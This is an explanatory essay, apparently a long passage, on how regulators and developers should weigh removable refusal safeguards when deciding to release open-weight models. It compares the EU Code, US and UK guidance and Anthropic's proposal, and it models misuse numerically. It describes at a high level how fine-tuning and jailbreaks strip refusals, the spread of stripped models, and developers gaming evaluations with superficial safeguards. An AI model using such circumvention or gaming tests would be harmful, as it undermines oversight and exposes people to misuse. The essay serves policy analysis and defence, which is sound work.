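The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Surprisingly, gpt-oss-120b may fall below that line. OpenAI reported 2.1 million processor-hours of training, and an H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training:

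2.1 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ operations per second ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations

Real training runs usually achieve much less than the maximum. The Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. Without a designation, though, the duties might not have covered the release that OpenAI tested heavily. The threshold could also cover too many models. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's code say they expected the duties to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. They cite estimates that hundreds of models could cross the threshold within a few years.

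Enforcement is weakest once people have downloaded a model's weights. The AI Office can order a company to stop distributing the model, but that won't delete existing copies. It can still fine the company and influence its next release. Anyone can complain to the Office about a suspected violation, so a researcher who removes a published model's safeguards and finds it dangerous can report the results there.

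### What the EU's code asks developers to test

The Act's duties are general, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one detailed way to meet them. Companies can comply by other means, and signing the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. But interface, a think tank, argues that the Code shows how the Commission is likely to interpret the Act. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, but the Act still binds companies that haven't signed.

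Under the Code's glossary, a "model" in a risk assessment generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions with "limited or no" mitigations. A developer therefore can't meet the Code by testing only the version it plans to publish.

The Code also requires developers to draw out what a model can do, using methods such as fine-tuning and better tools. They must at least match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model in each risk scenario. The Code gives no figure for this attack budget, and developers write the scenarios themselves. A developer worried about a lone novice might therefore try only a low-budget attack. That would be a mistake for open weights, because the novice can download a version whose safeguards a skilled team has already removed. The budget should reflect the most capable person or team likely to share a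 modified copy.

For a different threat, the theft of unpublished weights, Samwald and colleagues do give a figure: developers should protect against attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It would be odd to protect a model against thieves with that budget, then publish it after testing it against a $200 attack. The attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss had a computing budget roughly as large as the thieves' budget.

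The Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking, given how the developer plans to release the model. It doesn't define "sufficiently", so a developer could argue that resisting jailbreak prompts well is enough. That argument is hard to reconcile with the requirement to consider the release plan, since fine-tuning is one of the main things that publishing weights makes possible. The more a release decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the developer must test it, so a developer that doesn't rely on the model's refusals can test them less.

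Developers must also leave a safety margin for safeguards that people circumvent or deactivate, for tests that did not reveal all of the model's capabilities, and for later improvements in those capabilities. They must report to the AI Office how the risk with safeguards in place compares with the risk when testers have fully drawn out the model's capabilities. In the invented case, the Office would see both scores, 6 and 41, and could ask why the developer relied on the lower one. The public might see neither, because companies only have to publish summaries, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk.

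### Who tests, and what happens after a failure?

The Code normally requires independent outside evaluators as well as the company's own testers. Both should have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, such as one that never had refusal training, and enough computing power and staff to repeat tests. They should also have engineers who can fix refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A company may go ahead without outside evaluators if it searches early and can't find qualified ones, but it must then treat its risk estimate as more uncertain.

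Under the Code, a model whose risks are unacceptable can't go on the market as it is. The developer must add safeguards, restrict access or withhold the model, then assess it again. The Code also mentions withdrawing or recalling a model, which is useful for a hosted service but comes too late once weights have been published. Its example of offering limited access first and publishing the weights later suits open models better.

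However, the developer decides what counts as unacceptable. It sets, justifies and applies its own risk tiers. It must give the AI Office its report by the time the model goes on the market, but it doesn't have to wait for approval. If the Office agrees, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, provided the developer promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. With open weights, the Office might therefore receive the detailed evidence three weeks too late to do anything useful about that release.

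### When a model resembles one already judged safe

The Code has a lighter process for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Their developers don't have to get outside evaluations or give outside researchers free access to the models after release.

To qualify for a given risk, a model must meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
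- The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- No known difference between the two, including in their safeguards, would materially increase the risk.

This resembles a marginal-risk test, but it is stricter because the reference model must itself be acceptable. That model must have gone through the full risk assessment or been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, and there must be no good reason to think it unsafe. The developer must also have all the information it would need to assess that model fully, so downloading a rival's weights isn't enough.

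The Code also appears to stop companies from chaining comparisons. A model that skipped parts of the assessment hasn't completed it, so it shouldn't qualify as a reference for the next model. Otherwise, a developer could compare each model with a slightly less capable predecessor and, over several models, reach much higher capabilities without another full assessment.

Removable safeguards can still distort the comparison. In this part of the Code, "model" means a single version, and Samwald and colleagues don't specify which one. Suppose a company judged a hosted model acceptable because of its server filters, and now wants to publish the weights of a slightly weaker model. If the second model refuses many of the benchmark questions, it will seem even weaker than it is. The third condition should prevent the company from judging it acceptable on that basis, because the published model won't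 have the filters. A careful developer would compare the two models without refusals, then separately assess what changes when the weights are public.

The Code's rules on theft don't require a developer to secure a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. Each powerful open release can therefore end the security duties for weaker closed models, whatever safeguards the open model came with.

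### US guidance is much looser

The 2024 NTIA report advised the US government to monitor open-weight models instead of restricting them, and to be ready to act if the evidence of danger grew. It doesn't set a standard for developers to meet. President Biden had commissioned the report through an executive order. Özcan and colleagues note that President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

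*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) is aimed more directly at developers. The US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, published the second draft in January 2025 and took comments until March 15. NIST describes the document as guidelines, which are not binding.

State laws can impose duties where federal guidance does not. California has a frontier AI transparency law, SB-53, and New York has passed a frontier AI law too. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) combines material from the EU's code and SB-53 in a single sample policy. A company that follows the EU's approach in one policy for several jurisdictions might test model versions with few safeguards even where local law doesn't require it.

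### Testers who can change the weights

The UK AI Security Institute recommends "full-access audits", in which auditors can modify the model as well as send it prompts. In its view, testing the most a model can do after hostile fine-tuning is a crucial step before an open release. Its researchers rank these audits and training-data filtering as the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risk. They see filtering as a way to reduce the risk and audits as a way to measure it.

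This recommendation is clearer than the EU's code about which version to test, but it does not specify the attack budget or the score at which a developer should stop. The Institute lists keeping high-risk models closed as a strong defence, but does not define "high-risk". Its recommendations are voluntary, so even a clear failure would have no automatic consequence.

Casper and colleagues also argue that developers need to test open models under tampering, and they explain why no standard test exists yet. Researchers measure an attack's strength in training steps, examples, computing power or human effort, which are hard to convert into one another. Most studies focus on fine-tuning, but attackers can also merge models, remove parts of them or alter their internal activations. Testing every combination would be impractical, and nobody knows which attacks a tester can safely leave out.

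A March 2026 review warns that without common tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that improve their results. A rule that judged only the released version would strengthen this incentive, because refusal training is an easy way to improve those results. The review identified only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. In a related example, Thinking Machines tested Inkling variants trained to comply.

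Their agenda includes the question of whether a model that knows little biology because its training data was filtered would also make poor use of a search engine. It might, since human experts search for information better than novices do, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. If so, filtering would protect against more than *Deep Ignorance* suggests, because the papers left out of training would help only an attacker who already knew which ones to supply.

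### More choices than open or closed

*Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, proposes that access to a model depend on its demonstrated safety. Most models could remain fully open. Vetted researchers might still receive the weights of a model above a danger threshold, much as UK Biobank shares medical data with approved scientists. Others could use the model in a controlled environment without receiving the weights. If no form of release were safe, the developer would withhold the model.

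Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. The proposal doesn't specify which version of a model to test or how hard to attack it, and those choices could change the model's tier. Özcan and colleagues want "credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated" before a developer opens a model, and they describe TAR and unlearning as promising but early-stage methods. If an institute accepted a developer's own tests of those methods, a model could qualify for full release because of a safeguard that outsiders would soon break. The Centre for Future Generations, where Özcan and both colleagues work, has since repeated its call for tiered standards, with safety institutes again leading the work on thresholds.

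Staged access could also provide evidence that laboratory tests can't. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer could first offer fine-tuning on its own servers, without trying to block harmful training data, to see how people try to misuse the model before anyone downloads it. The most careful attackers might wait for the weights, but the results could still improve the developer's estimate of a realistic attack budget.

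Another option is to keep part of the model on the developer's servers and let users run the rest. The developer would keep some control over how the model was used, because users couldn't run all of it themselves. But attackers can already reconstruct small hidden portions of small models, and constant communication with the servers makes the model slower. Developers could also tie a model to particular hardware, or release it in encrypted form. Current methods for running encrypted models can handle only tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than gpt-oss-120b has. None of these is an open-weight release in the usual sense, but a developer could use them as intermediate steps.

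### What Anthropic asked for in July 2026

The argument over open weights intensified after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of copying US research. On July 24, technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which credits open-source software with creating a shared foundation for American engineers. The 77 organisations that signed it include Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

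Three days later, Anthropic published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who opposes a ban on open weights and calls models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He asks for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei thinks the tests would have to be global to work and that China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons.

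Anthropic argues that tests should settle whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce that danger. Its statement doesn't specify what testers should do to a model before testing it, but the results depend on this. If they tested every model as released, refusals would get full credit. If they removed the safeguards from every model, open or closed, a hosted model would lose credit for protections that its users can't remove. Applying the same principle to both would mean testing each model in the condition an attacker could realistically get it into, which differs between open and hosted models.

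Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome, because it sells access to closed models and free alternatives compete with them. PPC Land reports that critics accused it of favouring a ban to protect its business. Amodei replies that a ban would shield US companies from competition but do little about misuse, since criminals are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. Mandatory tests could still help Anthropic if they were expensive or if open models failed them more often. That possibility doesn't show that the tests would be wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at how regulators would design them.

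### How supporters of open models replied

The open letter came before Anthropic's statement. Amodei disputes the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He offers biology as a counterexample to the second, because producing a dangerous virus might take much less time than developing and distributing a vaccine.

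The law firm Mishcon de Reya later criticised Anthropic's proposals. It points out that Anthropic sells models to the US government and for defence, so Anthropic's objection seems to be to the wrong state having powerful AI. The firm accepts that this may be good US policy but denies that it is a safety argument. It also cites the breach of Hugging Face, which involved closed OpenAI models. The breach is a good reason not to assume closed models are safe, but it doesn't count against Anthropic's testing proposal, which covers closed models too.

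According to The Next Web, a US export-control order led Anthropic to switch off two of its models worldwide. Anthropic called the order disproportionate because other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already offered the capability that worried the government. Defenders of open weights make the same argument when they object that restricting one kind of model "does not remove the capability", which makes their criticism awkward for Anthropic. The argument concerns marginal risk, so it gives no reason to test a model with its refusals in place.

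### Comparing the rules

The table separates binding law from guidance and proposals. "Not set" means the published proposal leaves the point open. "Not checked" means the text may or may not address the point.

| Source | Status | Version to assess | Attack budget | Who tests | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | All relevant versions, including those with few or no safeguards | Match likely misusers | Developer and usually outside evaluators | Add safeguards, restrict or withhold |
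| California and New York laws | State law | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Draft guidance in 2025 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| NTIA report | Advice to government | Not set | Not set | Government monitors | Government may act later |
| UK AI Security Institute | Recommendation | Weights after hostile fine-tuning | Not set | Auditors with full access | Not set |
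| Özcan and colleagues | Proposal | Not set | Not set | Safety institutes set the methods | Restrict or withhold |
| Casper and colleagues | Research agenda | Weights after several kinds of tampering | Open research question | Developers and outsiders | Not set |
| Anthropic | Proposal for mandatory tests | Not set | Not set | Not set | Not set |

The table contains no explicit proposal that developers ignore every safeguard a user can remove. The framework by Tse and colleagues comes closer, because it allows full release only if the uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned versions are acceptable too.

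### One model, several verdicts

The invented model scores 6 with its refusals and 41 without them, and its developer's limit is 20. Suppose a rival open-weight model already scores 40. Each approach can then lead to a different decision:

| Approach | What counts | Likely verdict on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, strict reading | 41, because refusals don't survive fine-tuning | Withhold, though the developer could host the model |
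| EU Code, lenient reading | 6, if resistance to jailbreaks is enough | Publish |
| NTIA's marginal approach | A difference of 1 from the rival | Don't restrict, but keep monitoring |
| UK AI Security Institute | At least 41 after hostile fine-tuning | None without a pass mark |
| Özcan and colleagues, if they used the stripped score | 41 | Vetted access, or no release |
| Anthropic's mandatory tests | 6 or 41, depending on the test | Unclear |

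Under the strict reading of the EU's code, the developer can't use the rival to justify releasing the model. The rival would count as a reference only if it were acceptable itself, and its score of 40 is twice the developer's limit.

Even if everyone agreed to test stripped weights, some disagreements would remain. Suppose a developer filters its training data, and the model scores 15 without refusals. A $200 attack raises the score to 17, and a €1 million attack raises it to 26. The UK AI Security Institute's recommendation doesn't cover which result to use. Under the EU's code, the choice depends on which misusers the developer includes in its scenarios. The developer can publish the weights if it considers only novices working alone, but not if it includes even one well-funded group that might share its modified copy.

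## Which arguments for and against credit succeed?

People who would give removable safeguards no credit are usually thinking of a capable attacker, or someone who downloads a model the attacker has stripped of its safeguards, while those who would give some credit are thinking of the far larger number of users who never modify a model. Both kinds of user exist, so a developer has to estimate how many people a safeguard stops, for how long, and how much harm they would otherwise do.

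### One stripped copy can serve everyone

The first argument against credit is that determined attackers can remove the safeguards. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to consider the harm the model could do after malicious fine-tuning. Thinking Machines and Tse et al. take much the same view.

This argument alone covers only people who can strip a model's safeguards, but it extends to everyone else because some of those people share the stripped models. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had published stripped models on Hugging Face, 61% of which had published only one. These accounts produced about 89 original stripped models a month before an automated tool appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. Other people made roughly 1,800 compressed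 copies of one account's 192 models.

Copies of stripped models also remain available after the originals are taken down. The second-largest supplier of compressed models has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data, but copies of the 936 stripped models it published are still circulating.

Defenders of credit can reply that these counts mostly concern small models. About 41% of the stripped models in the 10a Labs data have between 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which limits misuse mainly to well-resourced groups. This is a good reason to think fewer people can misuse a very large model, but it gives little support for crediting the model's refusals, because someone who lacks the hardware for the stripped version can't run the original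 either. If they would have used the original through a hosting company, they may be able to pay for a hosted version without refusals, as they can with GLM-5.3.

Release is also permanent, as Dario Amodei notes in Anthropic's statement. A safeguard can still have value, but it has to last longer. Attackers will keep improving their methods for as long as the model is worth misusing, while the safeguard in the published copies stays the same. A test in launch week is therefore weak evidence of how well the safeguard will work a year later.

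### Most users never try to remove anything

Refusals help most against people who aren't trying very hard to misuse a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, although highly motivated attackers remain a concern. Someone who asks a chatbot for a threatening message in a moment of anger may give up when it refuses. The UK AI Security Institute makes much the same argument for bundled filters.

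This argument succeeds for casual misuse and accidents, but a developer can't apply the same credit when estimating the risk of biological attacks. Even for accidents, the amount of credit depends on how widely the safeguards are used after the download. Suppose 40% of a model's use goes through companies that switch on its filter, and the filter catches 80% of harmful answers in that use. It then prevents 32% of harmful answers overall. A developer that quoted only the 80% figure would make the filter seem 2.5 times as effective as it is.

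### Do refusals buy time for defenders?

A safeguard that eventually fails could still be useful if it gave defenders time to prepare. Time matters in cybersecurity because companies can use closed models to find and fix security flaws in their own systems before open models catch up. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports a UK AI Security Institute estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months.

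Refusals add very little to this gap. Free software can remove them in minutes, and a startup was selling access to GLM-5.3 without refusals within about a month of the model's release. A developer that wants to give defenders several months has to delay releasing the weights by that long.

Staged release, which Thinking Machines favours, gives defenders time to prepare. For example, Anthropic's Project Glasswing let selected organisations use a powerful hacking model before the public could. Under Tse and colleagues' thresholds, such preparation can make it acceptable to release a model that would not have been acceptable before.

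Delay helps less against biological threats, where defences take much longer to build. The delay argument therefore supports staged releases, particularly when the threat is hacking, but it gives little reason to credit refusals.

Supporters of open weights also argue that defenders need capable models because attackers will get them anyway. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* sums up their position as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". This argument for releasing models is hard to reconcile with crediting their safeguards, because if attackers will get an unrestricted model anyway, refusals in the next release won't stop them.

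### Would credit encourage better safeguards?

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, argue that it is "far too early to dismiss" tamper-resistant designs and unlearning, despite their weaknesses. They want developers to invest in improving both. A company might reasonably ask why it should pay for that research if the resulting safeguards will never count in a release decision.

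Ignoring every safeguard a user might conceivably remove would discourage developers from investing in safeguards, so the argument against that rule succeeds. But giving credit to any safeguard that works on release day would also discourage investment in ones that are harder to remove, because ordinary refusal training costs less and would earn the same credit. Casper and colleagues raise this concern when they warn that developers could game evaluations with superficial safeguards.

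Judging a model after a serious attempt to remove its safeguards gives developers a better incentive, because they get credit only for safeguards that work under attack. Refusal training that can be undone in minutes barely changes the model's risk score after the attack, while unlearning that survives lowers it.

### An invented example with 1,000 would-be misusers

Some invented numbers show how these arguments interact. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a new open-weight model, and all of them would get the help they wanted if it had no safeguards. Of these, 5% can remove the safeguards. The model's refusals stop 855 of the other 950 (90%), and the remaining 95 get past them with trick prompts. If nobody shares a copy without safeguards, the refusals reduce misuse by 85.5%.

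Now suppose there is a 99% chance that someone shares a copy of the model with the refusals removed, and that 90% of the people the refusals stopped would find it. On average, the refusals would then block only about 93 people, and the reduction would fall to about 9%.

The general formula is:

reduction in misuse = (1 − *t*) × *b* × (1 − *q* × *f*)

Here *t* is the share of misusers who can remove the model's safeguards, and *b* is the share of the remaining misusers whom the safeguards stop. The chance that someone shares a copy without safeguards is *q*, and *f* is the share of blocked misusers who would find it.

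The last column of the table adds a tamper-resistant model whose safeguards only 1% of misusers can remove, with a 20% chance that someone shares a version without them.

| | Refusals, no sharing | Refusals, sharing likely | Tamper-resistant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who can strip the model | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| People blocked at first | 855 | 855 | 891 |
| Chance that someone shares a copy | 0% | 99% | 20% |
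| Blocked people who find a copy, on average | 0 | 762 | 160 |
| People still blocked, on average | 855 | 93 | 731 |
| Reduction in misuse | 85.5% | 9.3% | 73.1% |

Once sharing is likely, better refusals hardly help. Even if refusals stopped all 950 people who can't strip the model, the reduction would rise only from 9.3% to 10.4%. Halving the share of blocked people who find a copy would raise it to 47%, but that share depends mostly on hosting sites, which the developer has little control over.

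The evidence supports a high *q* for popular models, but the right value for *f* is less clear. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* counted 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. This shows that stripped models are easy to find, but one person or automated system can download a model many times, and nobody knows how many of these users had first been refused by a model.

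### Where the formula is weak

The tamper-resistant model's 73% reduction in misuse is an average of two very different outcomes. The safeguard reduces misuse by 89% if nobody shares a copy, but by only 9% if somebody does. A developer that publishes the weights once will get one of these two results, so it should report the 20% chance of losing most of the protection alongside the average.

The 20% is also generous. In the original case, the chance of sharing would be 99% if each of the 50 capable people independently had about a 9% chance of uploading a copy. If tamper resistance reduced their number to ten without changing each person's chance of uploading, the chance that at least one of them shared a copy would be about 60%, and misuse would fall by 41%. Even this may be too optimistic, because people who aren't misusers, such as hobbyists and security researchers, also strip models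 and could share copies.

Refusals may stop far fewer than 90% of the people who can't modify a model. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards at least 64% of the time with simple techniques. If refusals stopped only 36% of these people, misuse would fall by 34% without sharing and by less than 4% with it.

The formula also leaves out time. Suppose a model is worth misusing for a year, and someone shares a copy without the safeguards after one month. Refusals would reduce misuse by 85.5% in the first month and by about 9% afterwards, which averages 15% over the year. If the safeguards held for nine months, the average would be 66%. Temporary protection could deserve substantial credit, but only if it lasted for much of the model's useful life. No current defence has held up well enough in outside tests to justify assuming it will last that long.

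### Many small harms or one catastrophe

The example treats all 1,000 people as equally dangerous. This is a reasonable simplification for everyday abuse such as fraud or harassment, where each person stopped means fewer victims. Even the 9% reduction could spare many people.

The argument for credit is weak when a catastrophe needs only one capable person. Suppose that, out of 1,000 would-be attackers, ten have the laboratory skills and materials for a biological attack, and eight of those ten can strip the model's safeguards or pay someone to do it. Refusals would stop 90% of the other two, or 1.8 people on average. The number of capable attackers who could get the model's help would therefore fall by 18% if nobody shared a stripped copy, but by only 2% if sharing was likely.

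A good reply to this is that skilled attackers may need the model least. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns help for novices, and refusals may stop many novices at first. But novices also benefit most from a copy whose safeguards someone else has removed. To give refusals much credit for reducing the risk of a catastrophe, a developer would have to show both that novices are the main danger and that they are unlikely to find such a copy. This would be hard to show for a popular model.

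A safeguard's value depends on how much harm it prevents, which a percentage alone doesn't show. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would do far more harm than a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks. Likewise, a 9% cut in fraud might prevent more harm than an 85% cut in a rare crime. A developer therefore needs to estimate the harm from each kind of misuse before it gives a safeguard any credit.

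### What if the danger is already public?

If anyone can already download an equally capable model with its safeguards removed, it may not matter whether the new model gets credit for its refusals. In the earlier hypothetical example, the new model scores 41 without safeguards and its rival scores 40 without them, so the release adds only one point even if refusals get no credit.

The comparison works only if the developer tests both models in the same condition. Suppose the new model scores 6 with its refusals and the rival scores 8. There are four possible comparisons:

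| New model | Rival | Apparent increase |
|---|---|---|
| Stripped, 41 | Stripped, 40 | +1 |
| As released, 6 | As released, 8 | −2 |
| Stripped, 41 | As released, 8 | +33 |
| As released, 6 | Stripped, 40 | −34 |

Comparing the two released versions mostly measures which model refuses more. If the new model scored 60 with its safeguards stripped, the second row would still show a two-point decrease. OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss was closer to the third row, which errs on the cautious side.

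*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) examines what can go wrong when companies lower their safeguards because a competitor's are weaker. Companies often can't verify a competitor's capabilities or find out what protections it has. This is less of a problem when the competitor's model has open weights, because the developer can download it and remove its safeguards too.

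The other objections still apply. A would-be attacker may never have heard of the dangerous model already available, but may hear about a heavily advertised new one. The new model may be easier to run. Attackers may also be able to do more with two models that have different strengths than with either alone. In all three cases, a new model can add risk even if its score is no higher than the existing model's.

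Accidents are another exception, because they tend to increase with the number of people using a model. Williams and colleagues give bad health advice as an example. If a new model reaches a million people who weren't using the rival, the rival's existence doesn't protect them. The new model's safeguards therefore still matter for accidents, even when they make no difference to a determined attacker.

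### Small steps can add up

Marginal risk has precedents outside AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a principle in European transport regulation that a new system should be at least as safe as the best existing ones. But safety-critical industries also have fixed limits. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable. Williams and colleagues say that an aviation company would be very unlikely to persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

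AI companies often use baselines that change as other models are released. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them made some comparison with competitors' models. Microsoft's framework mentions open-weight models. A dangerous open release can therefore make the next release look safer by comparison, and may give companies a reason to weaken the safeguards on closed models.

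Suppose developers agree to publish any model whose stripped score is no more than three points above that of the best existing open model. That model now scores 14, and everyone considers 20 the limit of acceptable danger. If each release adds three points, the third scores 23 and the tenth scores 44, yet no developer has broken the rule. Wallace and colleagues warned about this kind of progression when they assessed gpt-oss. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* likewise argues that comparing each new model with the riskiest ones already available can make it look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

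Each developer can also use the others' behavior to excuse its own. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies take into account the risks they expect from competitors, each may act recklessly because it expects the others to. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* raises the same objection to making marginal risk an official concept, saying it can justify "unacceptable risk-taking".

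That goes too far if it means ignoring the models that are already available. Withholding a model that scores 41 does little to prevent misuse when people can easily get one that scores 40. But this comparison alone is a poor standing policy. A developer should also report the model's score with safeguards removed against a fixed limit and against the best open model on a fixed date. In the example, the tenth release would then show an increase of 30 points instead of three, and outsiders could see that the limit had stopped working several releases earlier.

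### Three possible rules

Under full credit, the developer judges the model as released, and under no credit, a version that never received the removable safeguards. The intermediate answer, credit in proportion to durability, needs a more precise rule. One version, tested credit, is to judge the most dangerous version that testers can produce within a stated attack budget, then add a safety margin:

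publish only if *S*(*B*) + *m* < *L*

*S*(*B*) is the highest score that testers reach with any attack costing up to *B*, *m* is the safety margin, and *L* is the developer's limit. The attacks should include training the model on the hazardous subject as well as removing its refusals. Otherwise, a model could pass because it lacks knowledge that an attacker can cheaply restore.

The table applies the rules to two invented models, with a limit of 20 and a margin of 4. The first has only refusal training and scores 6 as released and 41 after the attack. The second has unlearning that works unusually well, and it scores 5 as released, 41 without the unlearning and 14 after the attack.

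| Rule | Refusals only | Durable unlearning | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | 41, withhold | 41, withhold | Add safeguards so early that no version without them exists |
| Full credit | 6, publish | 5, publish | Train the model to refuse questions like those in the test |
| Tested credit | 45, withhold | 18, publish | Choose a small budget, weak testers or a thin margin |

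Giving removable safeguards full credit is the easiest rule to game, and it gives the wrong answer whenever a copy without them is likely to spread. Full credit does suit a separate assessment of accidents, because most people will use the model with its safeguards in place.

Giving no credit is much safer, and for ordinary refusals it leads to the same decision as tested credit. But it would treat the second model as if its unlearning had failed, even though testers spent the whole budget trying to undo it. It also gives developers a reason to mix safeguards into the earliest stages of training, because they could then truthfully say they had no unprotected version to test.

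Tested credit gives sensible results for both models, but it is the most open to dispute. A developer could announce a budget of 5,000 fine-tuning steps, which sounds demanding but may cost only tens of dollars, as Casper and colleagues note. The budget should therefore cover money, data, skill and time, and someone outside the developer's release team should set it before testing starts. Testers should also keep some of their attacks secret, so the developer can't train the model against them.

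The margin has to allow for better attacks over the model's useful life. If the best attack raised the second model's score to 9 last year and 14 this year, a margin of 4 wouldn't cover another year of similar progress. Publishing the scores for several attack budgets would help outsiders judge whether the margin is large enough. A score that levels off at 14 as spending rises is more reassuring than one that is still rising at the largest budget tested.

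### The cost of too much caution

Testing every model against a million-dollar attack would also do harm, because universities and small companies couldn't afford it and some useful models would never be released. Tse and colleagues list benefits of open weights that would be lost, such as running a model where sensitive data can't leave the building and adapting models to languages that large companies neglect. Thinking Machines adds that researchers discovered how shallow refusals are only because they could study open weights directly. Having fewer open models could therefore slow research on better safeguards.

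A safety margin is justified because release is permanent. But delay has drawbacks too, and a margin so large that no model ever passes would amount to a ban.

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) offers a way to limit the burden. Testers can weigh what a test could reveal against the resources it takes, and start with the least demanding tests. If a model fails simple multiple-choice questions about a hazardous subject, that may be enough to rule out elevated risk. Only models that do well would need the more demanding attacks. For an open release, testers should remove the refusals before running even the least demanding tests, because a capable model can also score low by refusing to answer.
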